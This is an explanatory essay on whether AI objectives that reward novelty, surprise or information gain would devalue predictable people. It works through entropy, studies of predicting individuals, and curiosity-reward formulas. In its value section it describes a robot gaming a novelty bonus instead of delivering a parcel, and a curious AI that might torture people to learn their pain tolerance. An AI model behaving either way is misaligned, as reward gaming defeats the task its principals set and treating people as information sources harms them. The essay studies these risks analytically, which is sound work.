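# Would AI objectives that reward novelty or information devalue predictable humans?

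## The argument and the terms it needs

Many AI systems learn by trial and error. A programmer attaches a number, the reward, to outcomes such as winning a game, and the system adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. When such outcomes are rare, the system has little to learn from, so researchers often add an intrinsic reward, which the system computes from its own learning or influence. For example, it might earn points for entering an unfamiliar room or encountering an event it failed to predict. Empowerment, a related measure, scores a situation by how much an agent (anything that acts, whether a program or a person) could affect what happens next. Conservation biologists use comparable measures for a different purpose. When they cannot save every species, some give priority to species with few close relatives, because little else alive is like them.

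These measures began as tools for exploration and conservation, and ranking people was not their purpose. A very capable system that pursued one of them as its whole goal would rank people all the same, since it would have to decide what to protect and where to spend its resources. The worry is that the people it already understood would come out near the bottom. As an argument it runs:

1. An AI system has an objective that values people by the information, novelty or uniqueness they supply.
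2. That supply shrinks as the system models them better.
3. Advanced systems will model many people well.
4. So the objective gives those people less weight.

Premise 1 holds for a given system only if someone builds in an objective that rewards novelty or information, or if training produces one by accident. Several writers have proposed curiosity as a goal for very powerful AI, and their proposals bear directly on the premise. Moral philosophy about whether surprise or uniqueness adds to a person's worth is also relevant, because a designer who thinks it does has a reason to build in such an objective.

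The evidence on the second premise comes from the objectives' formulas and from experiments with agents that follow them. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews the standard novelty and curiosity bonuses and reports that they typically fall as a situation becomes familiar to the agent, as the premise requires. Empowerment may well behave differently, since people are often easier for an agent to influence when it can predict their reactions. The third premise depends on how well machines can predict what particular people will do.

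Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is comparative. If a system modelled everyone equally well, every person's score would fall, but their ranking might stay the same. People as a group would then lose value relative to whatever else in the universe was still hard to model.

### Ana, Ben and Cleo

Suppose three people each walk through one of four doors every morning. Ana takes the same door 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the time, with no pattern to the exceptions. Ben chooses at random, with each door equally likely. Cleo takes the doors in a fixed order that an observer can learn, such as 1, 2, 3, 4 and back to 1, but every few weeks she switches to a different order.

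Entropy is the average uncertainty, in bits, about an outcome before anyone sees it. For outcomes with probabilities *p*, entropy is H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and Ben's four equally likely doors have an entropy of 2 bits. *The limits of visitation entropy as a summary of mobility patterns* (de Sojo, Lehmann and Alessandretti, 2026) explains entropy as the smallest average number of yes/no questions needed to identify the outcome. Three questions that each halve the list will identify one of eight equally likely places, so the entropy is 3 bits.

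Ana's entropy is 0.24 bits, of which her usual door contributes 0.04 and the three exceptions 0.20. This means she takes about a quarter of a yes-or-no question per morning on average, which is possible because one question can cover several mornings. For example, "Did she use her usual door all week?" covers seven, and the answer is yes in about four weeks out of five.

The uncertainty about Cleo's door depends on what the observer knows. Someone who has only counted how often she uses each door sees four equal shares, which gives 2 bits, the same as for Ben. Someone who knows her current order and which door she took yesterday has almost no uncertainty left. The difference between these figures is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In symbols, I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), where H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty about Y that remains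 once Z is known. While Cleo keeps to one order, yesterday's door and today's share 2 bits. They share none for Ben, or for Ana, whose exceptions come without warning.

### Three meanings of "predictable"

In everyday speech, Ana is the predictable one. A regular person, in that sense, is someone whose choices vary little, so their entropy is low whoever observes them. Regularity is a property of the person's behaviour, so a better computer does not change it.

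Entropy is easy to misjudge from a short record, though. de Sojo and colleagues analysed the movements of 543,155 smartphone users and found a median of 77 visits to 19 places in a month. Records that short miss the places people rarely go, which makes people look more regular than they are. In a record of thirty mornings, there is a 40% chance that Ana uses her usual door every time, and an observer would then estimate her entropy at zero. Entropy also reveals little about how somebody lives. In an example from de Sojo and colleagues, two people both score about 2.3 bits, but one visits ten places and makes 56% of the visits to a single one, while the other spreads visits more evenly over five.

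A well-modelled person is someone about whom a given system has little left to learn. Premise 2 needs this definition, which describes a relation between a person and an observer. A person can be well-modelled without being regular at all. After a year of observing Ben, a system will have estimated that he has a 25% chance of choosing each door and that his past choices don't help predict the next one. Its predictions will be wrong three mornings in four, and further observation won't improve them. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even when an observer has a good estimate of how things stand, from uncertainty that comes from not yet having that estimate. The system's remaining uncertainty about Ben's choices is all aleatoric.

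*Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to distinguish how regular a person is from how well a system has modelled them. It shows that no forecasting method's accuracy can exceed the probability of the most likely next event, given everything that has happened so far. This limit is 97% for Ana and 25% for Ben, so a system that guesses correctly on a quarter of mornings has reached the limit for Ben but is far below it for Ana. The gap between a system's accuracy and the limit is a better sign of how much it has left to learn than the accuracy alone.

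| | Entropy from door counts | Best possible accuracy | Left to learn after a year of watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.24 bits | 97% | almost nothing |
| Ben | 2 bits | 25% | almost nothing |
| Cleo | 2 bits | close to 100% between changes | about 2.3 bits at each change |

Cleo's last entry comes from counting the orders she could switch to. Four doors allow six circular orders, so each time she switches she has five new ones to choose from. If these are equally likely, learning which one she chose provides log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information. An observer who knows that she always goes round in some order will work out the new one within three mornings.

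Phone records suggest that real people are a good deal like Cleo. Song, Qu and colleagues (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, studied three months of records from 45,000 users. If the typical user had moved at random among the places they visited, their whereabouts in any hour would have carried about 6 bits of uncertainty. Taking into account the order of visits and the time spent at each place reduced this to 0.8 bits and put the ceiling on prediction at about 93%. With visit frequencies alone, the equivalent of counting Cleo's doors, the typical ceiling was only about 30%. Someone asleep at home at three in the morning is usually still there at four, and *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (2016) attributes such high ceilings mostly to people staying put from one time slot to the next.

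The word has a third use, for people who are similar, meaning that they share most of their traits with other people who exist. The example of the doors doesn't show whether Ana is similar, because she may be the only person in town with her habit or one of a million. People can be regular without being similar. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* compares human movement patterns to fingerprints because each is distinctive enough to identify a person across separate datasets, even when the data cover a whole country.

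These meanings matter because different measures give low scores to different people. A system rewarded for unpredictability alone would keep favouring Ben and neglect Ana. A system rewarded for learning would eventually neglect both, but would return to Cleo whenever she changed her order. Under a measure modelled on species conservation, each person's score would depend on how many others are like them. Premise 2 needs rewriting for that kind of measure, because Ana's score falls when there are more people like her. A better model of Ana may reveal likenesses to her neighbours that a cruder model missed, but it does not create them.

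### What it means for an objective to "value" someone

The verb "values" in Premise 1 is also ambiguous. People value some things for what they lead to and others for their own sake. The value a thing has for its own sake is called final value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of helping people in need. Helping them is good because it is good that their needs be met, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. If we keep asking why, we eventually reach something that is simply good.

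Nothing in the concept of final value rules out novelty or uniqueness. The encyclopedia reproduces the philosopher William Frankena's list of candidates, which includes knowledge and "adventure and novelty". Uniqueness looks like a harder case, because it depends on how a thing relates to everything else, and an older tradition held that a thing's final value must rest on its internal properties. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, argued that the difference between ends and means is separate from the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, go on to defend the view that things, and persons too, can have final value because of their relations. So the idea of valuing people for being unique needs a moral argument for or against it, and cannot be dismissed as a confusion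 about words. Frankena's entry on novelty concerns what is good to have in a life, and a person whose life has little novelty can count as much as anyone.

Engineers usually reward novelty as a means to another goal. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel and a bonus of 1 point for every new room it enters. The direct route passes through three new rooms and earns 13 points. Wandering through fifteen new rooms without delivering the parcel earns 15, so the robot learns to wander. Forbes and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, warn that an added reward can change which behaviour is best in this way. They also offer a remedy, which Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, describe in intuitive terms as waiting until the last step of an episode and then subtracting all the bonus the agent has collected.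 The direct route is then worth 10 points and the wandering route 0. The bonus can still guide the robot's search while it learns, but it no longer affects which outcome ranks highest.

Suppose the robot learns about people instead of rooms, and its task is to bring everyone breakfast. With a corrected bonus, it would spend less time studying Ana once it knew her door, but it would still bring her breakfast because her meal earns the same task reward as Ben's. If novelty were its final aim, its objective would have no breakfast term, and premise 1 would hold in full. An uncorrected bonus falls between these cases, and Ana might get her breakfast late or not at all, depending on the size of the bonus. An agent with some other aim may also seek information about people as a means to that aim, and how it treats Ana depends mostly on whether its aim includes her.

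Including Ana in that sense means treating her as someone whose good counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what is good as such from what is good for someone. John's health is good for John even if he is a villain and his health makes the world no better. An objective can give weight to Ana's health because it is good for her. An objective that treats her as a source of information counts her health only as far as it affects what an observer can learn from her.

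A high score on an objective of the latter kind does not protect a person either. *Godseed* (2014), an essay on what goals a godlike AI might have, considers a machine that tries to hold as much true information as possible, and notes that this curiosity has little to do with benevolence. The machine might torture people to find out how much pain they can tolerate. Its victims would be the people it had most left to learn from, so under such an objective Ben and Cleo have reason to worry as well as Ana.

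## How well machines can predict individual people

The argument's third premise is that advanced systems will model many people well. Early support came from the phone records behind Song and colleagues' 93% ceiling, but that ceiling describes what an ideal forecaster could do, not what any machine has done. Xu and colleagues also explain that, for most users, up to 80% of the time intervals in these records could lack a location. Song and colleagues estimated entropy from how well each record could be compressed. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) reports that this method usually overestimates entropy when records are short. If so, the real ceiling is above 93%.

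Attempts to predict how people's lives would turn out went far worse. The Fragile Families study followed American children born around 2000, and in 2017 researchers competed to predict six outcomes for them at age 15, including school grades, perseverance and material hardship at home. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that all 160 submitted models, ranging from conventional statistics to machine learning, predicted poorly, even though interviewers had spoken to more than 4,200 families six times over 15 years.

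A follow-up, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), looks for the reasons. Some children with identical data had different outcomes, and no model using only those data can tell such children apart. This can happen because something important occurred after the data were gathered, because the survey left something out, or because it recorded an answer too coarsely. Much better records would solve the last two problems but not the first, so an error that is irreducible with one dataset can disappear with another. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) raises the possibility that lives are inherently unpredictable over the six years between the measurements and the outcomes.

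### Predicting a group and predicting a person

Suppose 60% of a town supports a new bus lane. A system given this figure can forecast a referendum accurately without being able to predict how any particular resident will vote. Language models have become fairly good at predicting how groups will respond. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a system small enough to run on a laptop, with no interviews or individual records to learn from, got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time.

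The second task calls for a "digital twin", a language model that uses information about a particular real person to answer questions as that person would. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found that twins could reproduce the average effects in behavioural experiments while providing little information about which individuals differed from the average. They point out that shuffling a set of simulated answers among the people in a study would leave the average and the spread unchanged, but would remove any information the answers carried about each person.

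Accuracy scores can hide this problem because people give many of the same answers. A system that always guesses the most common answer will often be right about each person without knowing anything about them.

### Agents built from interviews

The most successful test so far comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), revised in 2026 with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also filled in questionnaires, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Park and colleagues then gave the model different amounts of information about each person and had it predict that person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of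 American attitudes. They withheld the answers it had to predict and removed questions that overlapped with the interview.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographics only | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey, using a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
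| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row is included because people don't always give the same answer twice. Someone who is torn about a question may say yes in June and no in July, and it would be unfair to penalize a model for failing to match both. Researchers therefore often divide a model's accuracy by people's consistency with themselves. On that scale, the interview and survey together score 92%, but always guessing the most common answer scores 75%, so most of the 92% requires no knowledge of the individual. A more informative comparison measures how much of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's self-consistency a model closes. The interview and survey together close about two thirds of that gap, and the specially trained model closes nearly four fifths.

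Self-consistency, or how often a person gives the same answer twice, is a useful benchmark but not quite an upper limit on how well a model can predict them. Ana's doors on two separate mornings match 94% of the time (0.97² plus a little for the rare doors), but a system that always guesses her usual door is right 97% of the time. In general, if a person's two answers are independent and they give each possible answer with some probability *p*, the answers match with probability Σ *p*². This is never more than the largest *p*, which is the accuracy of always guessing their most likely answer. A good enough model could therefore predict people better than their own earlier answers do.

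A shorter interview would have worked nearly as well. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. In the economic games, the model predicted people's choices no better than the average choice did, with or without the interviews, and its predictions tended to be more rational and money-maximising than people's actual choices. People's own choices two weeks later predicted their original choices clearly better, so there was still something to learn about them.

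Three members of the team co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and a fourth holds equity in it. They collected the data and ran the first analyses before the company existed, but made the revisions afterwards.

### Questions the model has not seen before

Results were much weaker when researchers tested the twins on questions less like the material used to build them. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, finances, thinking and background. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people and put the same questions to the twins. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job.

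The researchers scored accuracy by distance, so a twin that answered 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 would get 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, the same language model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Adding hundreds of answers about each person therefore raised accuracy by only 0.014. The twins did somewhat better at ranking people, for instance by how much control they felt over their lives, but the average correlation with the real answers was only about 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

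That leaves open whether the twins were missing something or there was little more to find. To separate the two possibilities, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, used data from people who had answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. They subtracted the average answer to each question from each person's answer. If the average is 60 on a 100-point scale and Ana answers 80, her deviation is +20. They counted the part of a deviation that recurred the second time as stable and the rest as noise. Stable differences made up 61.2% of the variation between people, and noise made up the other 38.8%.

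The twins' predictions accounted for 5.3% of the variation, or about an eleventh of the stable part. An ordinary statistical method, trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, accounted for 15.4% using the same personal records, so the records held more information than the language model had extracted. Most of what the language model missed was specific to particular questions. For example, someone may like jazz and dislike coriander more than most people do, and a general description of their personality predicts neither. Participants' earlier answers to the same questions accounted for 58% of this question-specific part, while the language model accounted for about 10%.

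So the third premise is false of these twins for most topics, but better information could change that. Newer language models did not help by themselves, as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse on the data from Peng and colleagues than GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. Relevant information did help. Ahn and colleagues found that the twins captured far more of people's individual views on policies than of their answers elsewhere. Relevant information probably also explains much of the success with the General Social Survey, where the model was given people's answers to many related questions. Park and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a model given a record of someone's everyday computer use accurately predicted their later behaviour. An AI assistant that people use all day would have that kind of record.

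Some of the 38.8% may also be predictable. Two measurements a month apart cannot show whether an answer was random or reflected a change of mood or opinion that a closer observer would have predicted. For example, if a researcher checked Cleo's door on two mornings a fortnight apart while she kept to one order, the doors would never match and her behaviour would look completely random, but an observer who knew the order would predict both doors.

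### Choices in psychology experiments

Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in experiments, has had more success with choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They trained an existing model, Llama, on a dataset of more than 10 million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 experiments, including gambling games, memory tests and learning tasks, and held back a tenth of the participants for testing. At each step, Centaur received the instructions and everything the person had done so far, and assigned a probability to each possible next choice.

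Binz and colleagues scored Centaur by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the person made, so lower is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.56 for formulas that psychologists had designed for the individual experiments. In geometric averages, Centaur gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, and the formulas gave it about 57%. Centaur beat the formulas in all but one experiment and also did well on some experiments unlike any it had trained on.

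Critics doubt that Centaur predicts people's choices by modelling how they think. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order always to answer "J". Centaur largely did not follow the order and still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks. On two of them, it did so even when given only the person's previous choices. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their responses. Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

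These are serious objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind. They weaken the third premise less, because it requires only good predictions, however a system makes them. A shortcut would matter if it stopped working in new situations, and the evidence on that is mixed. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on the same data. When they hid the content of what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, the models lost 75.7% of what they had gained from training, so past choices alone cannot explain their performance.

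Oh and Gobet also found that model size hardly mattered on experiments in the training data. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, could match one with 70 billion. One would expect this if the models had reached a noise ceiling, where the only remaining prediction error comes from randomness in people's choices. Oh and Gobet caution that the limit could instead come from how they trained the models. On experiments outside the training data, the larger models were clearly better and showed no sign of a ceiling.

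Centaur's data also contain little about what distinguishes one participant from another across experiments. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 591 people complete several tasks and trained a model to use each person's choices in one task to predict their choices in another. When the two tasks came from different categories, such as gambling and sharing money, the new model gave people's actual choices probabilities 4% to 9% higher, in relative terms, than Centaur did. Some of that gain may come from training on these particular tasks. *HumanDec* (2026), a study of visual choices, found that using a person's four previous responses raised the probability given to their actual choice by only about 1%. People do carry habits from one situation to another, but those habits improve current models' predictions only slightly.

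### Which people are easier to predict

Peng and colleagues found their digital twins more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Park and colleagues saw similar gaps when their model had only demographic information. With interviews and surveys, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted education groups shrank from 6.9 percentage points to 2.7, and the gap between income groups shrank from 3.7 to 2.6. Gaps by race ranged from 1.8 to 3.6 points, depending on the information used, and gaps by gender were at most 0.8.

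Part of such a gap can arise because some groups answer less consistently, which makes them, like Ben, harder to predict however well a system has modelled them. In the same study, education groups differed by 3.5 points in how consistently they repeated their own answers, more than they differed in how well the model predicted them.

Models can also be worse at predicting unusual people. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had models read people's Facebook posts and fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. Reading the posts did not reliably improve the answers. The models tended to stay close to the middle of each scale, so they did better with people of average personality than with the very outgoing or the very anxious. The study used older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and a current model might do better. But the pattern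 fits the other twin studies, in which models rely heavily on what people in general would say. A system like that is best at modelling people who resemble many others, so it would tend to model those people well first, even if their daily choices were no more regular than anyone else's.

### Whether AI makes people more alike

If people are easier to model when they resemble each other, AI could help make the third premise true by making people more alike. Most of the evidence concerns writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites studies in which people who wrote with a language model's help converged in style, even when they used models from different companies. It also cites evidence that the resulting texts were less diverse across groups. The effect may depend on the writer. Students who already enjoyed writing tended to add their own thinking to what the AI produced,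 while those who struggled were more likely to adopt its text wholesale.

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that this homogenization could reinforce itself, because language models favour common phrases and ideas, which people absorb and then repeat in their own speech and writing. That is plausible, but studies of text written with AI cannot establish that people think or choose more alike when they work without it. People whose emails now sound the same may still disagree about music, money and politics as much as before.

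A model can also make people look more alike than they are. In 154 of the 164 outcomes that Peng and colleagues measured, the twins' answers varied less than those of the people they represented. If a system used the spread of its own simulations to estimate how much it had left to learn, it could treat people as well modelled when it had mostly modelled the average person.

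## Curiosity: rewards for novelty, surprise and learning

Being well modelled disadvantages a person only if the system's reward falls as its model improves. Curiosity rewards differ in whether this happens. The earliest, from 1991, reward an agent for failing to predict what happens next, and these errors continue even with a perfect model if what the agent observes is random. Most later ones try to reward only what the agent learns, so the reward runs out when there is nothing left to learn.

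In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) write an agent's total reward as r = rᵉ + β·rⁱ, where rᵉ comes from the task, rⁱ comes from curiosity, and β sets how much curiosity counts. Ana's value to an agent rewarded only for curiosity depends on the formula for rⁱ.

### Counting visits

The simplest formula rewards novelty by counting. An agent that meets a situation for the Nth time earns a bonus such as 1/√N, so the hundredth meeting earns a tenth as much as the first. Counting doesn't work when no two situations are exactly alike. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual generalisation, √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where φ is a list of numbers describing the situation and Λ is a running tally of the descriptions seen so far. Similar situations then share their counts. When every situation has its own entry in φ, the formula reduces to roughly 1/√N.

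After a year, Ana has used her usual door about 354 times, and seeing her use it again gives a reward of 0.05. Her rarely used doors give more, which brings her average to 0.07 a morning. Ben has used each door about 91 times, and his average is 0.10. Both averages shrink towards zero at the same rate, so Ben's stays about one and a half times Ana's.

Cleo's score depends on what the agent counts. If it counts doors, changing their order makes no difference, and she scores the same as Ben. If it counts pairs of consecutive doors, a new order includes pairs it has rarely seen. But four doors allow only twelve such pairs, so these become familiar too.

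### Prediction error

A second family of rewards is based on surprise. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define the reward as the surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability that the agent's model assigned to what the agent then observed. An outcome with p = 1 gives no reward, and each halving of p adds one bit to the reward.

On a usual morning, the agent's reward for watching Ana is −log₂ 0.97, or 0.04 bits. On one of her rare exceptions it is 6.6 bits, more than Ben ever yields. The average reward is 0.24 bits for Ana, which is her entropy, and 2 bits for Ben. Neither average falls further once the model is right. Burda and colleagues point out that, in a random environment, even a perfect model leaves the expected reward equal to the entropy of what happens next. So the agent gets, on average, about eight times as much reward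 from Ben as from Ana for as long as it watches them, although it has nothing left to learn about either. Rewarding prediction error therefore puts people with regular habits at a disadvantage, but it does not in itself penalise people for being well modelled.

Cleo falls in between. Suppose she changes her order without warning about once every four weeks. An agent that knows how she behaves is hardly ever surprised between changes, and its surprise averages about 0.3 bits a morning, close to the average for Ana.

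Many systems use squared error instead of surprisal, which gives a similar ranking (0.06 for Ana and 0.75 for Ben, if the agent predicts with the right probabilities). The best-known version comes from *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), by Deepak Pathak and colleagues. Its agent first learns which features of the scene help it work out what action it has just taken, then predicts only those features rather than the raw picture. This is meant to keep track of things the agent controls and things that affect it, such as a car that someone else is driving, and ignore everything else.

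This changes who loses out, because the agent's features may leave out the doors if it can't influence which door people take and their choice doesn't affect it. Ana and Ben then both score zero because they are irrelevant to the agent, not because of how predictable they are.

Random network distillation, another method from 2018, does not use forecasting. The designer gives a network f random settings that stay fixed, and the agent trains a second network f̂ to reproduce its output. The reward is the remaining error, ‖f(s) − f̂(s)‖², for the situation s the agent has reached. Since f always gives the same output for the same input, the error shrinks as the agent meets similar inputs again, and the reward behaves much like one based on visit counts. If the input were only the door number, the reward would fade for Ana, Ben and Cleo alike.

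### The noisy television

Ben's 2 bits a day illustrate a known defect of these rewards, which researchers call the noisy TV problem. An agent rewarded for failed predictions can earn points endlessly by watching television static, because static never becomes predictable. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. An agent predicting every pixel would stay curious about the leaves forever, although their motion makes no difference to anything it does.

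Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment. They had trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, mostly video games, without seeing the problem, so they built a maze to produce it. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the room farthest from the goal, which was worth 1 point. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it. With a curiosity reward added, they typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents reached the goal consistently when trained for much longer.

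Pathak's method can ignore noise that the agent can't influence, but *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that it fails when the agent can change the channel on a noisy television. If Ben picked a door whenever the agent rang a bell, his choices would be noise of this second kind, because the agent would trigger them.

Random network distillation can fall into a version of the same trap. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested it on a grid in which some cells showed a new random pattern at every visit. The reward for visiting those cells stayed high because each pattern was a new input, even though there was nothing to learn there. An agent watching Ben on video would face a similar problem, since no two recordings of a man walking through a door are identical.

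### Paying for what the agent learns

The usual repair is nearly as old as the problem. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed the prediction-error reward, also proposed in 1991 to pay for the fall in error over time. In its simplest form, this learning-progress reward is

rⁱ = (error before the latest update) − (error after it).

The agent gets no reward from static, because its prediction error never falls, or from something it already predicts perfectly, because the error is already zero.

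Hou and colleagues point out in *Curiosity-Critic* that a single update can greatly reduce the error on any cell, including a random one, so a crude version of this method still sometimes rewards noise. They train a second network to estimate what the error would have been before the update, and compare the new error with that estimate. They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, their reward is zero exactly when the agent has learned nothing.

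One of their tests resembles a comparison of Ana with Ben. An image of a handwritten 0 was always followed by the same image, and an image of a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The learning-progress reward fell to zero in both cases after about 150 steps. An earlier method that tries to subtract the noise took about 400 steps, and rewarded the two cases unequally before then. A third method, which rewards images unlike those already seen, kept giving higher rewards for the random digits.

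The repair removes the advantage that Ben's randomness gave him under prediction error. Once the agent knows his odds, he yields no reward, just like Ana. The discount therefore applies to everyone the agent models well, not only to people with regular habits. Engineers wanted to stop robots from staring at static, but the change also makes the argument's second premise true of this kind of reward.

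Designers have good practical reasons to switch to rewarding learning progress. Hou and colleagues also tested agents on a simulated car that must explore a valley, then added an action that replaced what the agent saw with random numbers. Their learning-progress agent's coverage of the possible positions and speeds fell from 76.5% to 67.0%, while the coverage of an agent using prediction error on Pathak's features fell from 90.9% to 12.8%. But without the noise, the learning-progress agent explored less than several of its rivals, so a designer whose environment has little noise might well keep one of the older rewards.

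**Compression progress.** Schmidhuber later recast the idea in terms of data compression. The agent stores everything it has seen, and when it finds a shorter way to write it down, it earns a reward equal to the number of bits saved. Suppose it has stored a year of each person's doors at 2 bits a morning, or 730 bits each. When it looks for patterns, Ana's record shrinks to about 90 bits, and Cleo's to about 110, plus a few bits to state the habit. Ben's doesn't shrink at all. The agent's reward is therefore about 640 bits for Ana, 620 for Cleo and zero for Ben. This formula gives the most reward for discovering the habits of regular people, but the agent can discover each habit only once.

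**Information gain.** This reward measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works. Let θ stand for the unknown facts, here the share of mornings on which a person uses each door. The reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old beliefs to the new ones,

rⁱ = Σ p(θ | new data) · log [ p(θ | new data) / p(θ | old data) ],

which is zero when the beliefs stay the same and grows as they move. VIME, a method from 2016, made this practical for neural networks. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, who reward a chatbot for working out what kind of user it is talking to, cite VIME as their inspiration.

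The gain from each new morning shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of mornings already observed. Because the four shares add up to 1, only three can vary freely. The plausible range for each narrows in proportion to 1/√n, so the agent's total uncertainty about the three falls like (3/2)·ln n. The next morning lowers it by (3/2)·[ln(n+1) − ln n], or roughly 3/(2n) nats (one nat is 1.44 bits).

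The result doesn't depend on the person's actual odds. It is the same for Ana and Ben, apart from a small difference early on, when the agent has hardly seen Ana's rare doors. After a month, another morning with either of them is worth about 0.07 bits. After a year it is worth 0.006 bits, and after ten years 0.0006.

Cleo is different because her changes make the agent's knowledge out of date. Each change gives the agent up to 2.3 bits of information about her new order. That averages 0.08 bits a morning over four weeks, and the average doesn't decline. She overtakes both of the others before the end of the first month, and by the end of the first year she is worth about fourteen times as much as either.

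This assumes that the agent is rewarded for learning about lasting habits. Belikov shows that the reward from the same formula never fades if the agent is learning about the current state of the world. Every throw of a fair die provides ln 6 nats about which face is up. Likewise, Ben's door provides 2 bits every morning, so the agent would again be rewarded for watching noise, as with the noisy television.

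### Agents that want only knowledge

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent whose only goal is to explore its world in the best possible way, without a teacher or an outside reward. No one could build it in full, because it considers an unlimited range of possible worlds, but it shows what a system with curiosity as its final aim would do.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compares three versions. Each agent starts with hypotheses ν about how the world works and a weight w for each one. It predicts an observation e by taking a weighted average over the hypotheses: ξ(e) = Σ w·ν(e). The "Shannon" agent's reward is −log ξ, which is the surprisal again. The "Square" agent's reward is −ξ, which is also higher for improbable observations. The "KL" agent's reward is the fall in the entropy of its weights, so it gets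 no reward unless its beliefs change.

Suppose the KL agent has just two hypotheses about Ben, that he always takes door 1 or that he picks at random, and gives each a probability of one half, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. If Ben takes door 3, that rules out the first hypothesis and the agent gets a reward of 1 bit. If he takes door 1, the probability of "always" rises to 0.8, the uncertainty falls to 0.72 bits, and the agent gets 0.28 bits. Once the agent is sure that Ben picks at random, it gets no more reward from watching him, while the Shannon agent still gets 2 bits every morning.

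Aslanides and colleagues ran simplified versions of these agents in a small grid maze containing a dispenser that gave rewards at random. In one setup, finding the dispenser resolved the agents' only uncertainty. The Shannon and Square agents then stayed beside it because it was the only remaining source of randomness, while the KL agent had nothing more to gain anywhere and wandered aimlessly. With a more open set of hypotheses, the KL agent went past the dispenser and had explored over 90% of the maze by step 440. At that point it was still getting small rewards from places it had already visited, as its estimates became more exact. The rewards from Ana and Ben tail off in the same slow way.

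Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, prove that the ideal KL agent does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it never takes. It could therefore finish learning how someone would react to an action without ever taking it.

| Reward | Ana | Ben | Cleo (changes about every four weeks) |
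|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts, 1/√N, after a year | 0.07, falling to zero | 0.10, falling to zero | 0.10, falling to zero, if the agent counts doors |
| Prediction error; Shannon agent | 0.04 bits on a usual day, 0.24 on average, for ever | 2 bits a day, for ever | near zero between changes, about 0.3 bits on average |
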